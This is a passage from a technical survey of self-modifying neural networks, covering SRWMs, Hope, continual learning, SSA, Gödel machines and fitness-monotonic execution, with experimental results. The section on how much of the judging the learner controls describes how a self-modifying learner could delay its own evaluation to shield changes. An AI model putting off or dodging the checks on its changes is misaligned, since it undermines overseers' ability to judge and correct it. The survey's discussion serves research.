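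The method did not improve models trained for one-shot learning from the start. It also did not help on tiered-ImageNet, another image dataset, where Irie and Schmidhuber reused their settings without tuning them. They tested only SRWMs, but the same objective could be applied to any network that learns from a sequence of examples, so a DeltaNet might gain as much.

Forgetting is a more serious problem for a system that is supposed to keep learning. Networks that learn one task after another with ordinary gradient descent tend to lose the earlier skills, a failure known as catastrophic forgetting. In *Metalearning Continual Learning Algorithms*, Irie, Csordás and Schmidhuber found that SRWMs do the same when they learn by rewriting themselves. Their remedy was to change what gradient descent optimises. For two tasks A and B, the training loss has three parts:

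- the error on A after the network has read examples of A;
- the error on B after it has read examples of A and then B;
- the error on A after it has read both.

Only the third part penalises forgetting. The table compares three SRWMs on a sequence of four five-class tasks: handwritten digits 0 to 4, photographs of objects and animals, digits 5 to 9, and clothing. None of these datasets appeared in training.

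| Training loss | First task, after one task | First task, after all four | Fourth task, after all four | Average of all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two tasks, no penalty for forgetting | 71.1% | 24.6% | 36.1% | 30.0% |
| Two tasks, with the penalty | 75.4% | 64.3% | 31.2% | 43.9% |
| Three tasks, with the penalty | 89.7% | 78.9% | 30.1% | 50.9% |

Without the penalty, the network ended up scoring near chance on the first task. Adding the penalty helped it retain much more, but it then had trouble learning new tasks. The last model in the table scored 59.2% on the clothing task when trained on that task alone, and 30.1% when it was the fourth task in the sequence.

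When the team left the third part of the loss out of training, the training curves show that it still fell at first along with the other parts, while the network could learn only one of the two datasets. The error on the remembered task began to rise once the network could also learn the second. The network preserved old knowledge only when the score used to train W₀ rewarded doing so.

Split-MNIST is a standard test that divides the ten digits into five pairs and presents them in turn. In the harder version, the network must choose among all ten digits. After further training on sequences of five Omniglot tasks, an SRWM reached 84.3% on this version, compared with 79.0% for the best competing method and about 20% for several well-known hand-designed methods. None of these methods could store and replay old examples.

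That result is partly because the team saved the model that did best on held-out MNIST digits. In the easier version of the test, a model chosen this way scored about 84%, but one chosen by its performance on photographs scored 75.2%.

The method had trouble with longer sequences and harder images. Accuracy on sequences of Omniglot tasks fell from 92.3% with five tasks to 82.0% with ten and 67.6% with twenty. More data could also lower accuracy. A model trained with five examples per class dropped from 74.6% to 65.5% on Split-MNIST when it received fifteen per class.

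The team then put SRWM layers on top of a large pretrained vision model and tested it on two harder benchmarks, Split-CIFAR100 and 5-datasets. The model scored 68.3% and 61.5% on simplified versions with two classes per task. Methods that adapt a pretrained model by learning prompts had scored between 81% and 89% on the full versions. Some of the tasks were too hard for the SRWM even on their own, so forgetting only partly explains its low scores.

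The paper does not compare SRWMs with DeltaNets trained on the same loss, so the SRWMs' successes may come from the loss and not from self-reference. Inspecting the networks did not show which was responsible, because even this small model had 128 separate matrices changing over time, and the researchers found the learned procedures very hard to interpret.

### Nested Learning and the Hope architecture

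Google researchers later built self-modification into larger language models. *Nested Learning* (Behrouz et al., December 2025) sorts the parts of a model into levels by how often they update. In a trained transformer, for example, attention responds to every new token (a word or piece of a word), while the weights in the feedforward layers never change. During training, momentum, a common addition to gradient descent, moves the weights using a running sum of past gradients. The paper treats that sum as a small memory with its own learning problem, so even a simple network trained with momentum has two levels.

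They also call backpropagation, the standard way to calculate gradients in a deep network, a self-referential process. For one layer, the gradient-descent update is

new W = W − α · δ ⊗ x

where x is the layer's input and δ is the error signal for its output. This has the form of a fast-weight update, with x as the key and the error signal in place of the value. Because δ depends on the current weights, the weights help to produce the signal that changes them. In the one-weight example from the beginning, the same input and target gave a gradient of −8 when w was 1 and −4.8 when w was 1.8.

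By this definition, almost every trained neural network is self-referential. That is a much weaker property than the one Schmidhuber proposed in 1993. Weights trained by backpropagation influence the size and direction of their next change, but people choose the formula and the step size, and the correct answers come from the data. An SRWM also uses a formula it cannot change, but its weights generate the key, value and learning rate used in that formula.

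The Hope architecture, from the same paper by Behrouz and colleagues, is self-referential in this stronger sense. It builds on Titans, an earlier design whose memory learns as the model processes input. In Titans, fixed weights produce the keys, values and learning rates for that memory. Hope replaces those weights with more memories, each a small two-layer network that also changes as the model processes input. Only the weights that produce queries stay fixed.

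Each memory M generates its own target by applying itself to the current value: v̂ = M(v). In the simplest case, where the memory is a single matrix, it then changes as follows:

new M = αM − η (Mk) ⊗ k − η (Mk − v̂) ⊗ k

α is the share of the old memory to keep, and η is the learning rate. The second term removes some of what the memory returned for the key k, and the third moves the memory's output for that key towards the target. Other memories, which all follow the same rule, generate k, v, α and η. To save time, Hope calculates these quantities for a whole chunk of text at once, using the memories as they stood when the chunk began. Hope can therefore change how it learns only between chunks, while an SRWM can do so at every step.

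Hope then passes the result through a chain of feedforward networks that update at different speeds. The slower networks are meant to keep information that the faster ones have overwritten.

Behrouz and colleagues trained Hope and several competing models from scratch on about 50 billion tokens, then tested how well each model could find items hidden in long texts. The table shows percentage accuracy on texts of about 16,000 tokens.

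| What the model has to find | Transformer | Titans | Hope |
|---|---|---|---|
| A passkey | 79.8 | 100 | 100 |
| A number | 94.2 | 75.4 | 78.2 |
| A long identifier | 40.8 | 21.2 | 24.8 |
| One item among several similar ones | 61.4 | 8.2 | 14.8 |
| The answers to several queries | 29.8 | 9.4 | 14.2 |
| Several values for one key | 21.5 | 8.2 | 11.4 |

Hope and Titans both scored perfectly on the first test, and Hope beat Titans by three to seven points on the other five. The transformer, which keeps every token available instead of compressing the text into a fixed-size memory, scored far higher than both on those five. Hope differs from Titans in both its self-modifying memories and its chain of feedforward networks, so these scores cannot show how much each contributed.

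The paper's most striking results on continual learning come from networks that update at different speeds, not from self-modification. In one test, language models learned to translate two unfamiliar languages, Manchu and Kalamang, from material in their input. An ordinary model's performance collapsed when it had to learn one after the other, while a version of Hope with three extra levels of memory almost matched what the ordinary model achieved when learning each language alone. This version, Hope-Attention, has standard attention in place of the self-modifying memories, and so does the version tested on learning new categories of text.

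### Self-modification in a vision model

VisionHOPE, which Peng and colleagues introduced in September 2026, applies the self-modifying memories to general image recognition. The network scans an image along its rows and columns, in both directions, using separate memories for each of the four scans. Each row or column is one chunk, so the first row can change the memories that produce the keys, values and learning rates for reading the second. These memories are matrices, as in the equation above, whereas Hope uses two-layer networks.

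Peng and colleagues report competitive results on three standard benchmarks: ImageNet-1K for classifying images, COCO for detecting objects, and ADE20K for labelling the parts of a scene. Such a network can therefore do ordinary vision work, but competitive accuracy alone doesn't show that changing the learning rule within an image makes the network more accurate.

A small example gives an idea of how severe the instability was that the team had to control. With v̂ = Mv, the update simplifies to a multiplication:

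new M = M (αI − η (2k − v) ⊗ k)

where I is the identity matrix, which leaves M unchanged. Suppose the key has length one, the value points in exactly the opposite direction, α is 0.9 and η is 1. The update then multiplies what the memory returns for that key by 0.9 − 3 = −2.1. If the same conditions held for ten steps, the response would grow more than 1,600-fold. With the team's limits on the learning rate, η falls to 0.05 in this example and the factor becomes 0.75, so the response shrinks.

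## What stays fixed when the starting weights are trained

An SRWM can change every weight in its matrix, but its starting weights W₀ must be set separately. Gradient descent set them in the SRWM experiments described so far, so it was an outer optimizer in the ordinary sense. People chose its formula, step size and the loss it reduced.

Schmidhuber's 1993 design uses the same arrangement. The network starts from random weights and rewrites itself as it works through a training sequence. Gradient descent then adjusts the starting weights to reduce the total error across all time steps and training sequences. This favours starting weights that make good use of the network's ability to change itself. Schmidhuber wrote that usefulness is "solely defined by conventional performance evaluations". In earlier systems, one network changed another, but Schmidhuber did not count them as self-referential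 because some of their weights could be changed only by gradient descent. By that standard, an SRWM layer is self-referential, but the complete models that Irie and colleagues built around it are not, because they also contain weights that only gradient descent can change.

### The fixed parts of a trained SRWM

| Part | What sets it | Can the running network change it? |
|---|---|---|
| The matrix W | Gradient descent sets W₀, and the matrix then changes itself | Yes |
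| The form of the update (outer product, delta rule, softmax, sigmoid) | People | No |
| The number and size of layers and heads | People | No |
| Other layers, such as the vision network | Gradient descent | No |
| The loss or reward | People | No |
| The moment when the weights return to W₀ | People | No |

Some of these limits are practical. Irie and colleagues note that an SRWM could in principle replace any weight matrix, but using it in their vision networks would have required special code for convolutions.

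The last row matters more for learning to learn. In the video games, the weights returned to W₀ at the end of every episode, so an agent lost whatever it had discovered about how to learn unless gradient descent had built it into W₀. Gradient descent also traced the effects of weight changes through only 50 steps of play, and the useful changes needed longer than that to build up.

The loss is fixed during training, but nothing enforces it afterwards. A running SRWM keeps every change it makes, without any test of whether the change helped. Irie and colleagues warn that the self-modifications may not preserve the training objective in the long run.

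Later designs also rely on an outer optimizer. Behrouz and colleagues explain that in Hope, ordinary training across all sequences sets the initial state of every self-modifying memory. *AutoHebb* (2026) describes "self-modifying" networks whose changeable weights start each episode at zero. Gradient descent on a classification loss sets everything else, including the learning rate and how fast the changes decay.

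### Moving the weights into memory

If gradient descent sets the starting values anyway, an ordinary network with a memory can do whatever a self-referential one can. Kirsch and Schmidhuber show this in their Observation 2.2, which compares two kinds of system:

self-changing network: (new φ, y) = g(φ, x)

network with memory: (new h, y) = f(θ, h, x)

Here x is the input and y the output. The symbol φ stands for everything in the self-changing network, including its weights, all of which it can change. The other network has fixed weights θ and a memory h, such as the activations that a recurrent network carries from one step to the next. For any self-changing network, it is possible to build a memory network that emulates it:

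1. Store the starting values φ₀ in the initial memory h₀.
2. Choose fixed weights θ that make the network read φ from memory, perform the calculation g, give the resulting output and write the new φ back.
3. Feed both networks the same first input. They give the same output, and the memory now holds the self-changing network's new weights. The second step therefore also matches, and so does every later one.

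A network with one weight w is enough to show this. Let its output be y = wx, and let it then add half of that output to its own weight:

new w = w + 0.5y

The emulator has a memory cell h in place of w. It computes y = hx and then h + 0.5y, using a fixed weight of 0.5. If both start at 2, they produce the same numbers:

| Input | w or h before | Output | w or h after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
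| 2 | 3 | 6 | 6 |
| 1 | 6 | 6 | 9 |

The 0.5 belongs to the hard-wired update formula of one network and to the fixed weights of the other. Neither network can change it.

The emulator has to multiply two changing numbers, h and x, whereas an ordinary layer multiplies changing activations by fixed weights. LSTMs can do this because their gates multiply one activation by another. A network without such gates may only approximate the product, and because each step starts from the result of the last, small errors can accumulate. This is one reason the proof requires a "sufficiently large" network.

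Conversely, a self-referential network can represent any memory network by treating both θ and h as parts of φ and copying θ unchanged at every step.

In *Meta Learning Backpropagation And Improving It*, Kirsch and Schmidhuber (2020) had already replaced every weight of an ordinary network with a tiny LSTM, whose memory stores what the weight would have stored. The LSTMs share the same few fixed parameters and pass messages forwards and backwards between layers. With suitable parameters, the system carries out backpropagation as it runs, taking the errors as inputs. They also trained the shared parameters to find new learning algorithms, some of which worked on pictures of clothing after training on handwritten digits. An outer loop still set the shared parameters, using either gradient descent or an evolutionary method.

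### Representable, but at what cost?

Observation 2.2 concerns which functions a network can represent if it is large enough and has the right values. It does not guarantee that training will find those values or that the emulator will be practical to run.

The most obvious drawback is size. A recurrent network would need a million units to store a million changing weights, and a trillion fixed weights to connect them all. Sharing parameters, as in the system of tiny LSTMs, removes the need for most of these fixed weights. An SRWM also avoids the problem because it uses its weights as memory, so d units give it on the order of d² changing values instead of d.

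Liu, Andoni and Hsu (2026), in *Fixed Universal Transformers*, study a related case. They prove that one transformer with fixed weights, all of them 0 or 1, can reproduce any transformer of a given shape. The description of the target transformer is stored in the embedding, the matrix that converts each input token into a list of numbers. For a target with two attention heads and three layers, their construction uses lists of 1,024 numbers, while a standard transformer of that shape would use 56. With several heads, the required length grows exponentially with the number of layers, and they prove that this growth is unavoidable for any emulator that copies the target's attention patterns.

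Their experiments also show a difference between what a network can represent and what training finds. One task was to find the previous occurrence of a symbol, move to the symbol after it, and repeat this three times. With its internal weights fixed and only the embedding and output matrices trained, the emulator got 39.2% right, compared with 20% for guessing. A fully trained transformer got 99.5%. Liu and colleagues attribute the gap to the difficulty of training. The emulator reached 100% once they added two standard components that stabilise training, although their proof does not cover the usual form of one of them, layer normalisation.

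Results on the parity task (is the number of 1s odd or even?) are consistent with the equivalence. An SRWM solved the task and a DeltaNet, which has a memory and fixed slow weights, did not, but Observation 2.2 requires only that some memory network can match the SRWM, and an LSTM did.

Grazzi, Siems and colleagues (2024), in *Unlocking State-Tracking in Linear RNNs Through Negative Eigenvalues*, traced the DeltaNet's failure to a limit in its hard-wired update. If its memory is a single number, the key has length one and the new value is 0, each write multiplies the memory by 1 − β. With β between 0 and 1, a run of 1s can only shrink the number or leave it unchanged. With β = 2, each write multiplies it by −1, so the memory alternates between 1 and −1, as parity requires. According to *DeltaProduct* (2025), doubling the DeltaNet's learning rates is enough for a single layer to handle the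 task.

Grazzi and colleagues prove that, at finite precision, no network of this linear kind can track parity over arbitrarily long inputs if its updates can never flip a sign in this way. The SRWM's success therefore shows that its update escapes a restriction built into the standard DeltaNet, but not that self-reference is the only way to escape it. Changing the range of β is also more efficient, because the update stays linear in the memory and a computer can process many steps of a sequence in parallel, which the self-referential and recurrent versions do not allow. They trained modified models with up to 1.3 billion parameters, which matched the originals on general language modelling, and the modified DeltaNet did better on code and mathematics.

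Kirsch and Schmidhuber note that sharing variables or multiplying them together may make an architecture easier to train or less prone to overfitting. An SRWM could have these advantages without being able to represent anything new.

### In-context learning

Large language models are the most familiar example of learning with fixed weights. If a prompt contains a few words and their translations into an invented language, a model may translate the next word correctly with its weights unchanged. This is in-context learning, which Irie and Gershman define as learning a new task from demonstrations in the input. A transformer stores a key and a value for each token it has read, and this growing memory takes the place of h in the equivalence.

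*Learning without training* (Dherin, Munn and colleagues, 2025) shows how closely such a memory can resemble a weight change. In a transformer, an attention layer combines information from the context and passes the result to a feedforward layer. The paper proves that, in a simplified version, adding one outer product to the feedforward weights has the same effect on the output as including the context. Suppose attention outputs (1, 2) with the context and (1, 0) without it. A row of feedforward weights (3, 0.5) then returns 4 with the context and 3 without it. Changing the row to (4, 0.5) makes it return 4 without the context.

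The model does not compute this change when it runs, and the change needed depends on the token being processed. The change is another way of describing one calculation, so it does not make a transformer self-referential. The team also writes the series of changes as gradient descent, but notes that any series of additive changes can be written this way. The comparison is more informative in a special case with simplified attention and hand-picked weights, where reading the examples is equivalent to one real step of gradient descent on them.

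Training determines how general the learning in memory becomes. According to *General-Purpose In-Context Learning by Meta-Learning Transformers* (2022), networks trained on few tasks memorise them. With more tasks, they learn to identify the task, and with more still, they learn how to learn. An architecture's memory size predicted success better than its number of parameters. This result favours designs with large memories, such as transformers and perhaps SRWMs, whether or not they can change all their weights. In all these cases, an outer optimizer sets the weights that make the learning possible.

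### Removing the outer optimizer

Self-reference adds no expressive power as long as an outer optimizer sets φ₀ for one kind of network, or θ and h₀ for the other. Kirsch and Schmidhuber argue that this changes without the optimizer. In fitness-monotonic execution, only the network itself generates new values, so a weight it cannot change has no way to get a good value.

Choosing among versions of the network would not solve this problem, because the experiments start from one random network and every later version would inherit its unchangeable weights. In the one-weight example, suppose the emulator's fixed weight had randomly started at 0 instead of 0.5. Its memory would stay at 2 forever, and every version to choose from would be identical. If the network could also change that weight, it might still start badly, but it would have a chance of improving the weight.

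Kirsch and Schmidhuber qualify the argument in a footnote. They write that fixed random values might suffice if the network could still modify itself enough to implement any desirable behaviour or learning algorithm, but they did not test this.

Two later results make the suggestion more plausible. Liu and colleagues prove that a large enough transformer with random weights can, with probability 1, perform the same emulation as their hand-built one. In *Expressivity of Neural Networks with Random Weights and Learned Biases* (2024), Williams, Ryoo and colleagues froze a network's random weights and trained only its biases, the constants added to each unit's input. They prove that a wide enough network trained this way can, with high probability, approximate any continuous function on a bounded set of inputs. In one experiment, they used the same random weights in a network with 32,000 hidden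 units for seven image-recognition tasks, training different biases for each. On most tasks, the network did about as well as fully trained networks of the same size.

Random fixed weights can therefore leave a network very flexible. However, gradient descent found the remaining values in both sets of experiments, so neither shows that a network could find them by changing itself.

Observation 2.2 also suggests a way around the requirement. People could write an emulator's fixed weights by hand so that it carries out the SRWM equations on numbers stored in its memory. The fixed weights would then do the same job as the SRWM's hard-wired formula, and everything that needed tuning would be in the memory, where the network could change it. A network without an outer optimizer therefore must be able to change every value that still needs improving, but its other numbers can stay fixed.

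Yom deliberately makes a similar choice. The weights and activations of Yom's agents change over time, but they follow fixed "laws of motion" that the agents cannot rewrite. Because there is no separate, trainable learning rule, anything an agent learns about how to improve must be stored in its weights and activations. Yom acknowledges that performance probably depends on how well people design the laws.

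The networks that Kirsch and Schmidhuber tested also have a fixed part, their architecture, which people chose. Because fitness-monotonic execution needs no gradients, Kirsch and Schmidhuber suggest that a network could eventually change its architecture too, by adding or removing neurons or replacing its operations.

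## Accepting or rejecting self-made changes by measured reward

A self-changing network can make itself worse as easily as better. Without gradient descent to find good starting weights in advance, a method must evaluate the changes after the network makes them. The success-story algorithm (SSA), from the 1990s, undoes changes that have not raised the rate of reward. Fitness-monotonic execution (FME), from 2022, stores the changed versions and gives the better ones more running time.

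### A stack of checkpoints

*Shifting Inductive Bias with Success-Story Algorithm, Adaptive Levin Search, and Incremental Self-Improvement* (Schmidhuber, Zhao and Wiering, 1997) describes a learner with a single life. Its clock starts at zero and never resets, even when a new task begins. Everything the learner does, including learning, takes time, and it aims to earn more reward per unit of time.

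*Reinforcement learning with self-modifying policies* (Schmidhuber, Zhao and Schraudolph, 1997) defines a learner's policy as all of its modifiable components, and a learning algorithm as anything that modifies them. If the policy includes the learning algorithm's settings, the learner can change how it modifies itself. The policy in the 1997 SSA experiments was a table of probabilities rather than a neural network, but SSA can be used to evaluate any kind of change that a computer can save and reverse.

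SSA uses a stack, which is a list where the newest entry is always the first to come off. It also records checkpoints, each of which notes the time and the total reward so far. The procedure is short:

1. Before the learner changes part of its policy, SSA puts a copy of the old part on the stack.
2. Every so often, SSA calculates the average reward per unit of time since the newest checkpoint and since the one before it. If there is only one checkpoint, it uses the average over the learner's whole life for the comparison.
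3. If the rate since the newest checkpoint is higher, all the changes stay, and SSA adds a checkpoint for the present moment.
4. Otherwise SSA restores everything that the learner has changed since the newest checkpoint, deletes that checkpoint and returns to step 2.

When the procedure stops, the surviving checkpoints satisfy a chain of inequalities:

R(t)/t < (R(t) − R(t₁))/(t − t₁) < (R(t) − R(t₂))/(t − t₂) < …

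Here R(t) is the total reward up to the present time t, t₁ is the oldest surviving checkpoint and t₂ is the next. The average reward from each checkpoint to time t must be higher than the average from the checkpoint before it. One successful comparison at the top of the stack is enough, because earlier checks have already ordered the older checkpoints.

Suppose a learner has earned 50 units of reward by time 100. It has checkpoints at time 60, when its total was 20, and at time 80, when its total was 38.

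| Measured from | Reward since then | Time since then | Reward per unit of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of life | 50 | 100 | 0.5 |
| Checkpoint at time 60 | 30 | 40 | 0.75 |
| Checkpoint at time 80 | 12 | 20 | 0.6 |

The rates should rise from each row to the next, but 0.6 is lower than 0.75, so SSA undoes the changes made since time 80. Those changes would have seemed acceptable compared with the lifetime average of 0.5, but the learner had earned reward faster between times 60 and 80, at a rate of 0.9 (18 units in 20 steps). Because 0.75 is higher than 0.5, SSA then keeps the remaining changes made since time 60 and adds a checkpoint at time 100.

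SSA can later undo any change it has kept. If reward now slowed sharply and the total had reached only 60 by time 200, the reward rate would be 0.1 since time 100, 0.29 since time 60 and 0.3 over the whole life. SSA would undo both sets of changes and return the learner to the policy it had before time 60. That might be a mistake, because the task may simply have become harder, and SSA cannot distinguish a harder task from a bad change. Schmidhuber and colleagues concede that the method makes little sense in an environment where reward keeps falling whatever the learner does.

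An early change gets credit for all later reward, including reward earned after further changes. A change that earns little by itself can therefore survive if it leads the learner to make better changes and the benefit arrives before a check removes it. This lets SSA favour better learning as well as better behaviour, without a separate level for each.

SSA's evaluation is crude, however, because the learner has only one lifetime and each change is evaluated on a single stretch of experience. A lucky stretch therefore counts as much as a real improvement. SSA also evaluates all the changes between two checkpoints together, so a useless change can survive alongside a useful one. It doesn't guarantee that the learner will find the best policy or improve at any particular speed, and a learner that never changed itself would trivially satisfy the criterion.

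### Mazes and arithmetic

The first use of SSA in the 1997 paper had no self-reference, so it tested the acceptance rule on its own. The learner had to find programs that led an agent through a maze of 23 by 23 squares. It built them from nine instructions, such as "walk until the square to the left is free, then turn left". It searched with Levin search, which tries programs that are both probable and quick before the others. Whenever a program reached a goal, a fixed formula raised the probabilities of its instructions, which made similar programs more likely next time.

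The maze had seven goals, each further from the start than the last. The learner had to find the nearest four for ten rounds, then the nearest five for ten rounds, and so on up to seven. In one version, the team reset the learned probabilities whenever they added a goal, and in the other, the learner kept them.

| Probabilities when a goal was added | Total steps without SSA | Total steps with SSA | Changes in force at the end, without SSA | Changes in force at the end, with SSA |
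|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reset | 1.67 million | 1.05 million | 377 | 61 |
| Kept | 1.82 million | 0.87 million | 996 | 63 |

SSA saved many steps in both versions. Holding on to earlier learning made the learner slower overall without SSA, but faster with it.

Without SSA, for example, learning to reach the fifth goal made the sixth harder to reach. The simplest program for the fifth goal ended with an instruction that the sixth did not need, and learning this program shifted the probabilities heavily towards that instruction. The search for the sixth goal then went on for a long time without reward. As the rate of reward fell, SSA undid some of these shifts, which restored some of the probability of the jump instructions that the sixth goal's program needed.

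SSA also made the learner less sensitive to its learning rate. With SSA, it solved every task at all 95 rates tested. Without SSA, a learner that kept its probabilities succeeded only at small rates. The table uses the best rate for each version. The SSA learner also had a little random noise in its rate, which helped it but would have hurt the learner without SSA. Each total comes from a single simulation, so the exact savings are uncertain.

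Even under SSA, keeping old knowledge led to worse final results. In the final round for each set of goals, the learner that kept its probabilities needed 9,920 steps in total, compared with 6,230 for the one that started afresh. The old probabilities helped it find acceptable solutions to new tasks quickly, but these were not the best ones.

Another experiment added self-reference. Schmidhuber and colleagues gave the learner 50 program cells, each with its own probabilities for seven instructions:

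- four that add, subtract, multiply or copy numbers in memory;
- one that jumps back to the first cell;
- one that raises a chosen probability anywhere in the table by 15% and rescales the others in that cell;
- one that ends a series of self-made changes and prepares the next SSA check.

The learner moved through the cells, drawing instructions at random according to these probabilities. Only the instruction that raised a probability could change the policy. Its own probability was in the table, as were the probabilities of the numbers that determined which entry it changed. The learner could therefore alter how often it changed its policy and which entries it changed.

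The task was to calculate five functions of increasing difficulty: x + y, then x + y − z, and then the square, fourth power and eighth power of x + y − z. An answer within 0.0001 of the right one earned a reward of 1, and harder functions became more common as reward sped up. After about 100 million trials the learner calculated the eighth power almost perfectly. The most probable program in its table was:

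1. Subtract y from z.
2. Subtract the result from x, which gives x + y − z.
3. Multiply the result by itself.
4. Multiply the result by itself again.
5. Multiply the result by itself once more.
6. Jump back to the start.

Random search would have needed about 10¹⁷ trials to find a solution, a billion times as many. Much of the difference is due to the order of the tasks. From the second function on, each needs one more multiplication than the one before, so the learner could build the program a step at a time.

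The learner made about 500,000 changes to itself, of which only about 200 were still in force at the end. It also adjusted how often it changed itself. It began using the instruction that raises probabilities much more often soon after the start, and much less often near the end, when there was little left to learn.

That pattern looks like learning to learn, but it is hard to say how much learning to learn contributed. The team say it is difficult to find out how far the learner used its self-changing instructions to improve how it used those same instructions. They did not compare it with a learner whose changes came from a fixed random procedure, under the same SSA checks and sequence of tasks. Such a learner might have done nearly as well, or failed completely.

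The same design also worked in a larger environment, a space of 600 by 500 pixels in which two agents could each see only 50 pixels ahead. They had to find keys and open doors for each other before one of them could reach a goal. At first they reached it about once every 300,000 steps. Within 130,000 trials, the average trial across four simulations had become 60 times shorter. Several versions of Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning method, failed at the task.

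### How much of the judging the learner controls

SSA gives the learner some control over the acceptance rule. The instruction that ends a series of changes takes a number, which sets how many rewards must arrive before the next check. In the general design, the learner chooses this number and can "temporarily protect" itself from evaluation by making it large. In the arithmetic experiment, the experimenters fixed it at five.

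A learner could in principle exploit this by putting off every check, but several features limit the benefit. The learner cannot make further changes while it waits, and the clock keeps running, so a long wait with little reward counts against the changes when the check comes. No probability in the table can fall below 0.001, so the learner can never eliminate the instruction that leads to a check. It also cannot change the rewards or the clock. SSA lets the learner control the update rule and the timing of the acceptance rule, but not the comparison or the score.

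### A harder test two decades later

*Learning to learn with active adaptive perception* (2019) revisited SSA and compared it with a deep reinforcement learner with a conventional, fixed update rule. The tests used ten easy and ten hard mazes of 13 by 13 squares. The agent could sense only whether the four neighbouring squares were free. It earned a reward for reaching the goal and was then moved to the start or a random square, with no signal that an episode had ended.

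There were three kinds of SSA learner. The first was a plain one that resembled the learner in the arithmetic experiment. The second could also adjust the weights of a small neural network and use its output as advice. The third could decide when to train and when to follow the deep learner. The table shows the rate of reward near the end of each run as a share of the best possible rate.

| Learner | Easy mazes | Hard mazes, fixed start | Hard mazes, random start |
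|---|---|---|---|
| Plain SSA learner | just above 0.3 | 0.025 | 0.02 |
| SSA learner with a small network | just above 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.08 |
| Deep learner alone | about 0.7 | about 0.4 | about 0.4 |
| SSA learner in control of the deep learner | just above 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.5 |

The plain SSA learner acquired little more than a general sense of direction, and on the hard mazes it stopped improving early. Judging changes by reward is of little use if the learner seldom produces a change worth keeping. The comparison favours the deep learner in one respect, because it counted only moves in the maze as time, while the original version of SSA counts computing time against the learner. Most of the SSA learners finished the hard mazes in 20 to 60 hours of computing, while the deep learner took 40 to 50 days.

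The combined learner had the best average on the hard mazes, although its lead over the deep learner alone was not statistically significant. The deep learner sometimes got stuck in side corridors. The combined learner used the deep learner for 70–90% of its moves near the goal, where the deep learner chose good moves, and for 20–60% in misleading corridors. SSA evaluated when to use the deep network, but not what the network learned, because the network's training steps never went on the stack.

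The experiments also showed that the number of surviving changes can overstate how many are useful. This number jumped just before the end of each run, because SSA had tested the latest changes only a few times and had not yet removed the useless ones. Some of the 200 survivors in the arithmetic experiment may also have remained only because they were recent.

### Proof instead of measurement

SSA lets a change take effect and evaluates it later. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, instead proposed a program that can rewrite any part of its own code, but only after proving that the rewrite is useful. The program starts with axioms that describe its hardware, its initial code, its environment and its utility function, such as the reward it can expect over the rest of its life. It then searches for a proof that switching to some new code now has higher utility than continuing to search.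 The utility of continuing includes the chance of finding better rewrites later, so a rewrite that passes this test is better than waiting for any alternative. The program can rewrite its proof searcher in the same way. It can even replace its utility function, but only if the replacement is better according to the current one. However, the program has to ignore every improvement it cannot prove. Gödel's incompleteness theorem implies that any consistent formal system that includes arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, and limits on time and memory prevent the program from proving many more.

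Later systems named after the Gödel machine rely on evidence instead of proof. According to *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* (2026), the Darwin Gödel Machine, an AI agent that edits its own code, replaces the proof with a benchmark score and adds an archive of earlier versions. In *Statistical Gödel Machines*, Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025) accept a change only with a statistical certificate of improvement, which is weaker than a proof but stricter than a benchmark score alone. Their method also limits the total risk of error across all changes, since small risks add up. If the scoring measure stays fixed, the system's true performance will very probably never fall, but it may not rise. SSA offers no such protection against luck. Stricter tests take more time, though, and reject some real improvements for lack of evidence.

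### More running time for better versions

SSA follows one learner through one life. FME, the method of Kirsch and Schmidhuber, keeps many versions of a network and lets them compete for running time. It works as follows:

1. Create one self-referential network with random weights, and put it in a store.
2. Pick a version from the store at random, favouring those with a higher average reward.
3. Run that version for 1,000 steps in its environment. It receives inputs, acts and rewrites its own weights as it goes.
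4. Put the resulting version in the store as well.
5. Go back to step 2.

The network has three stacked SRWM layers with 32 hidden units. A layer with 32 inputs and 32 outputs has 3,200 weights, 100 for each input: 32 for the outputs, 32 for the key, 32 for the query and four for the learning rates. All the weights start at small random values, so the network initially changes itself in an arbitrary, untrained way.

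FME needs randomness because it would keep producing the same successor if every run of the same version went the same way. The randomness comes mainly from the network, which samples its actions from probabilities it computes, and from the environment, which may respond unpredictably. Kirsch and Schmidhuber also tried feeding random noise into the network as an extra input, but this did not improve performance when the other two sources supplied enough variety.

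A buffer stores versions of the network in 100 buckets, sorted by score. The buckets divide the current range of scores evenly, so if scores ran from 0 to 1, a version with an average reward of 0.634 would go in the bucket for 0.63 to 0.64. Each bucket keeps its 100 most recent versions, so the buffer holds at most 10,000.

FME sorts versions into buckets by score and picks higher-scoring buckets exponentially more often. A bucket's chance of being picked doesn't depend on how many versions it holds, so a large number of poor versions can't use up the running time. The paper gives the base of the exponential as e²⁰ but not the scale on which it applies. If it covers the whole range of scores, each bucket gets about 22% more runs than the one below, and the top ten get 86% of all runs when every bucket is occupied. If it applies from one bucket to the next, FME almost always runs a version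 from the top bucket. The method also allows greedy selection, which runs only the current best version.

Suppose the first network, A, scores 0.5. One run turns it into B, which scores 0.7. FME later picks A again, and different random choices turn it into C, which scores 0.3. All three stay in the store, but B gets the most running time, and its successors may score even higher. The versions form a branching tree, whereas SSA keeps a single sequence of versions and removes the latest ones when reward slows down. Kirsch and Schmidhuber argue that this single history makes SSA harder to run in parallel on modern hardware and may slow its exploration.

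SSA has the advantage of crediting an early change for the reward that later changes bring. FME does not raise a version's score when its successor does well. Under FME, a version that is good at improving itself but poor at the task therefore gets little running time, unless one of its few runs happens to produce a high-scoring successor.

In 1997, Schmidhuber and colleagues reserved the term "learning to learn" for methods that measure how early learning affects later learning and use the result to choose between learning strategies. SSA does this by design. FME measures only reward, so it can favour better ways of learning only indirectly, through the rewards earned by the versions they produce.

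### Two bandits and a pole

Kirsch and Schmidhuber tested FME on three small problems. On two of them, they also ran a hill-climbing method that replaced the network's own changes with random noise added to its weights, then chose among the results. They tuned the size of the noise. The comparison is fair because the two methods differ mainly in their update rule.

The simplest problem was a two-armed bandit, a choice between two levers where one always gives a reward of 1 and the other always gives 0. After about 40 rounds of self-modification and selection, FME had found a network that always chose the rewarded lever. Hill climbing did equally well. This shows that a random network can rewrite itself into a useful one without gradient descent, but on this problem its own changes were no better than random noise. The problem is also very easy, since trying each lever once reveals the answer.

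In CartPole, a harder task, the network pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole balanced on it. FME needed many more rounds than on the bandit, but over five random seeds it improved faster than hill climbing. The network it found kept the pole up for about 100 steps, well short of the 200 or 500 steps at which the usual versions of the task end.

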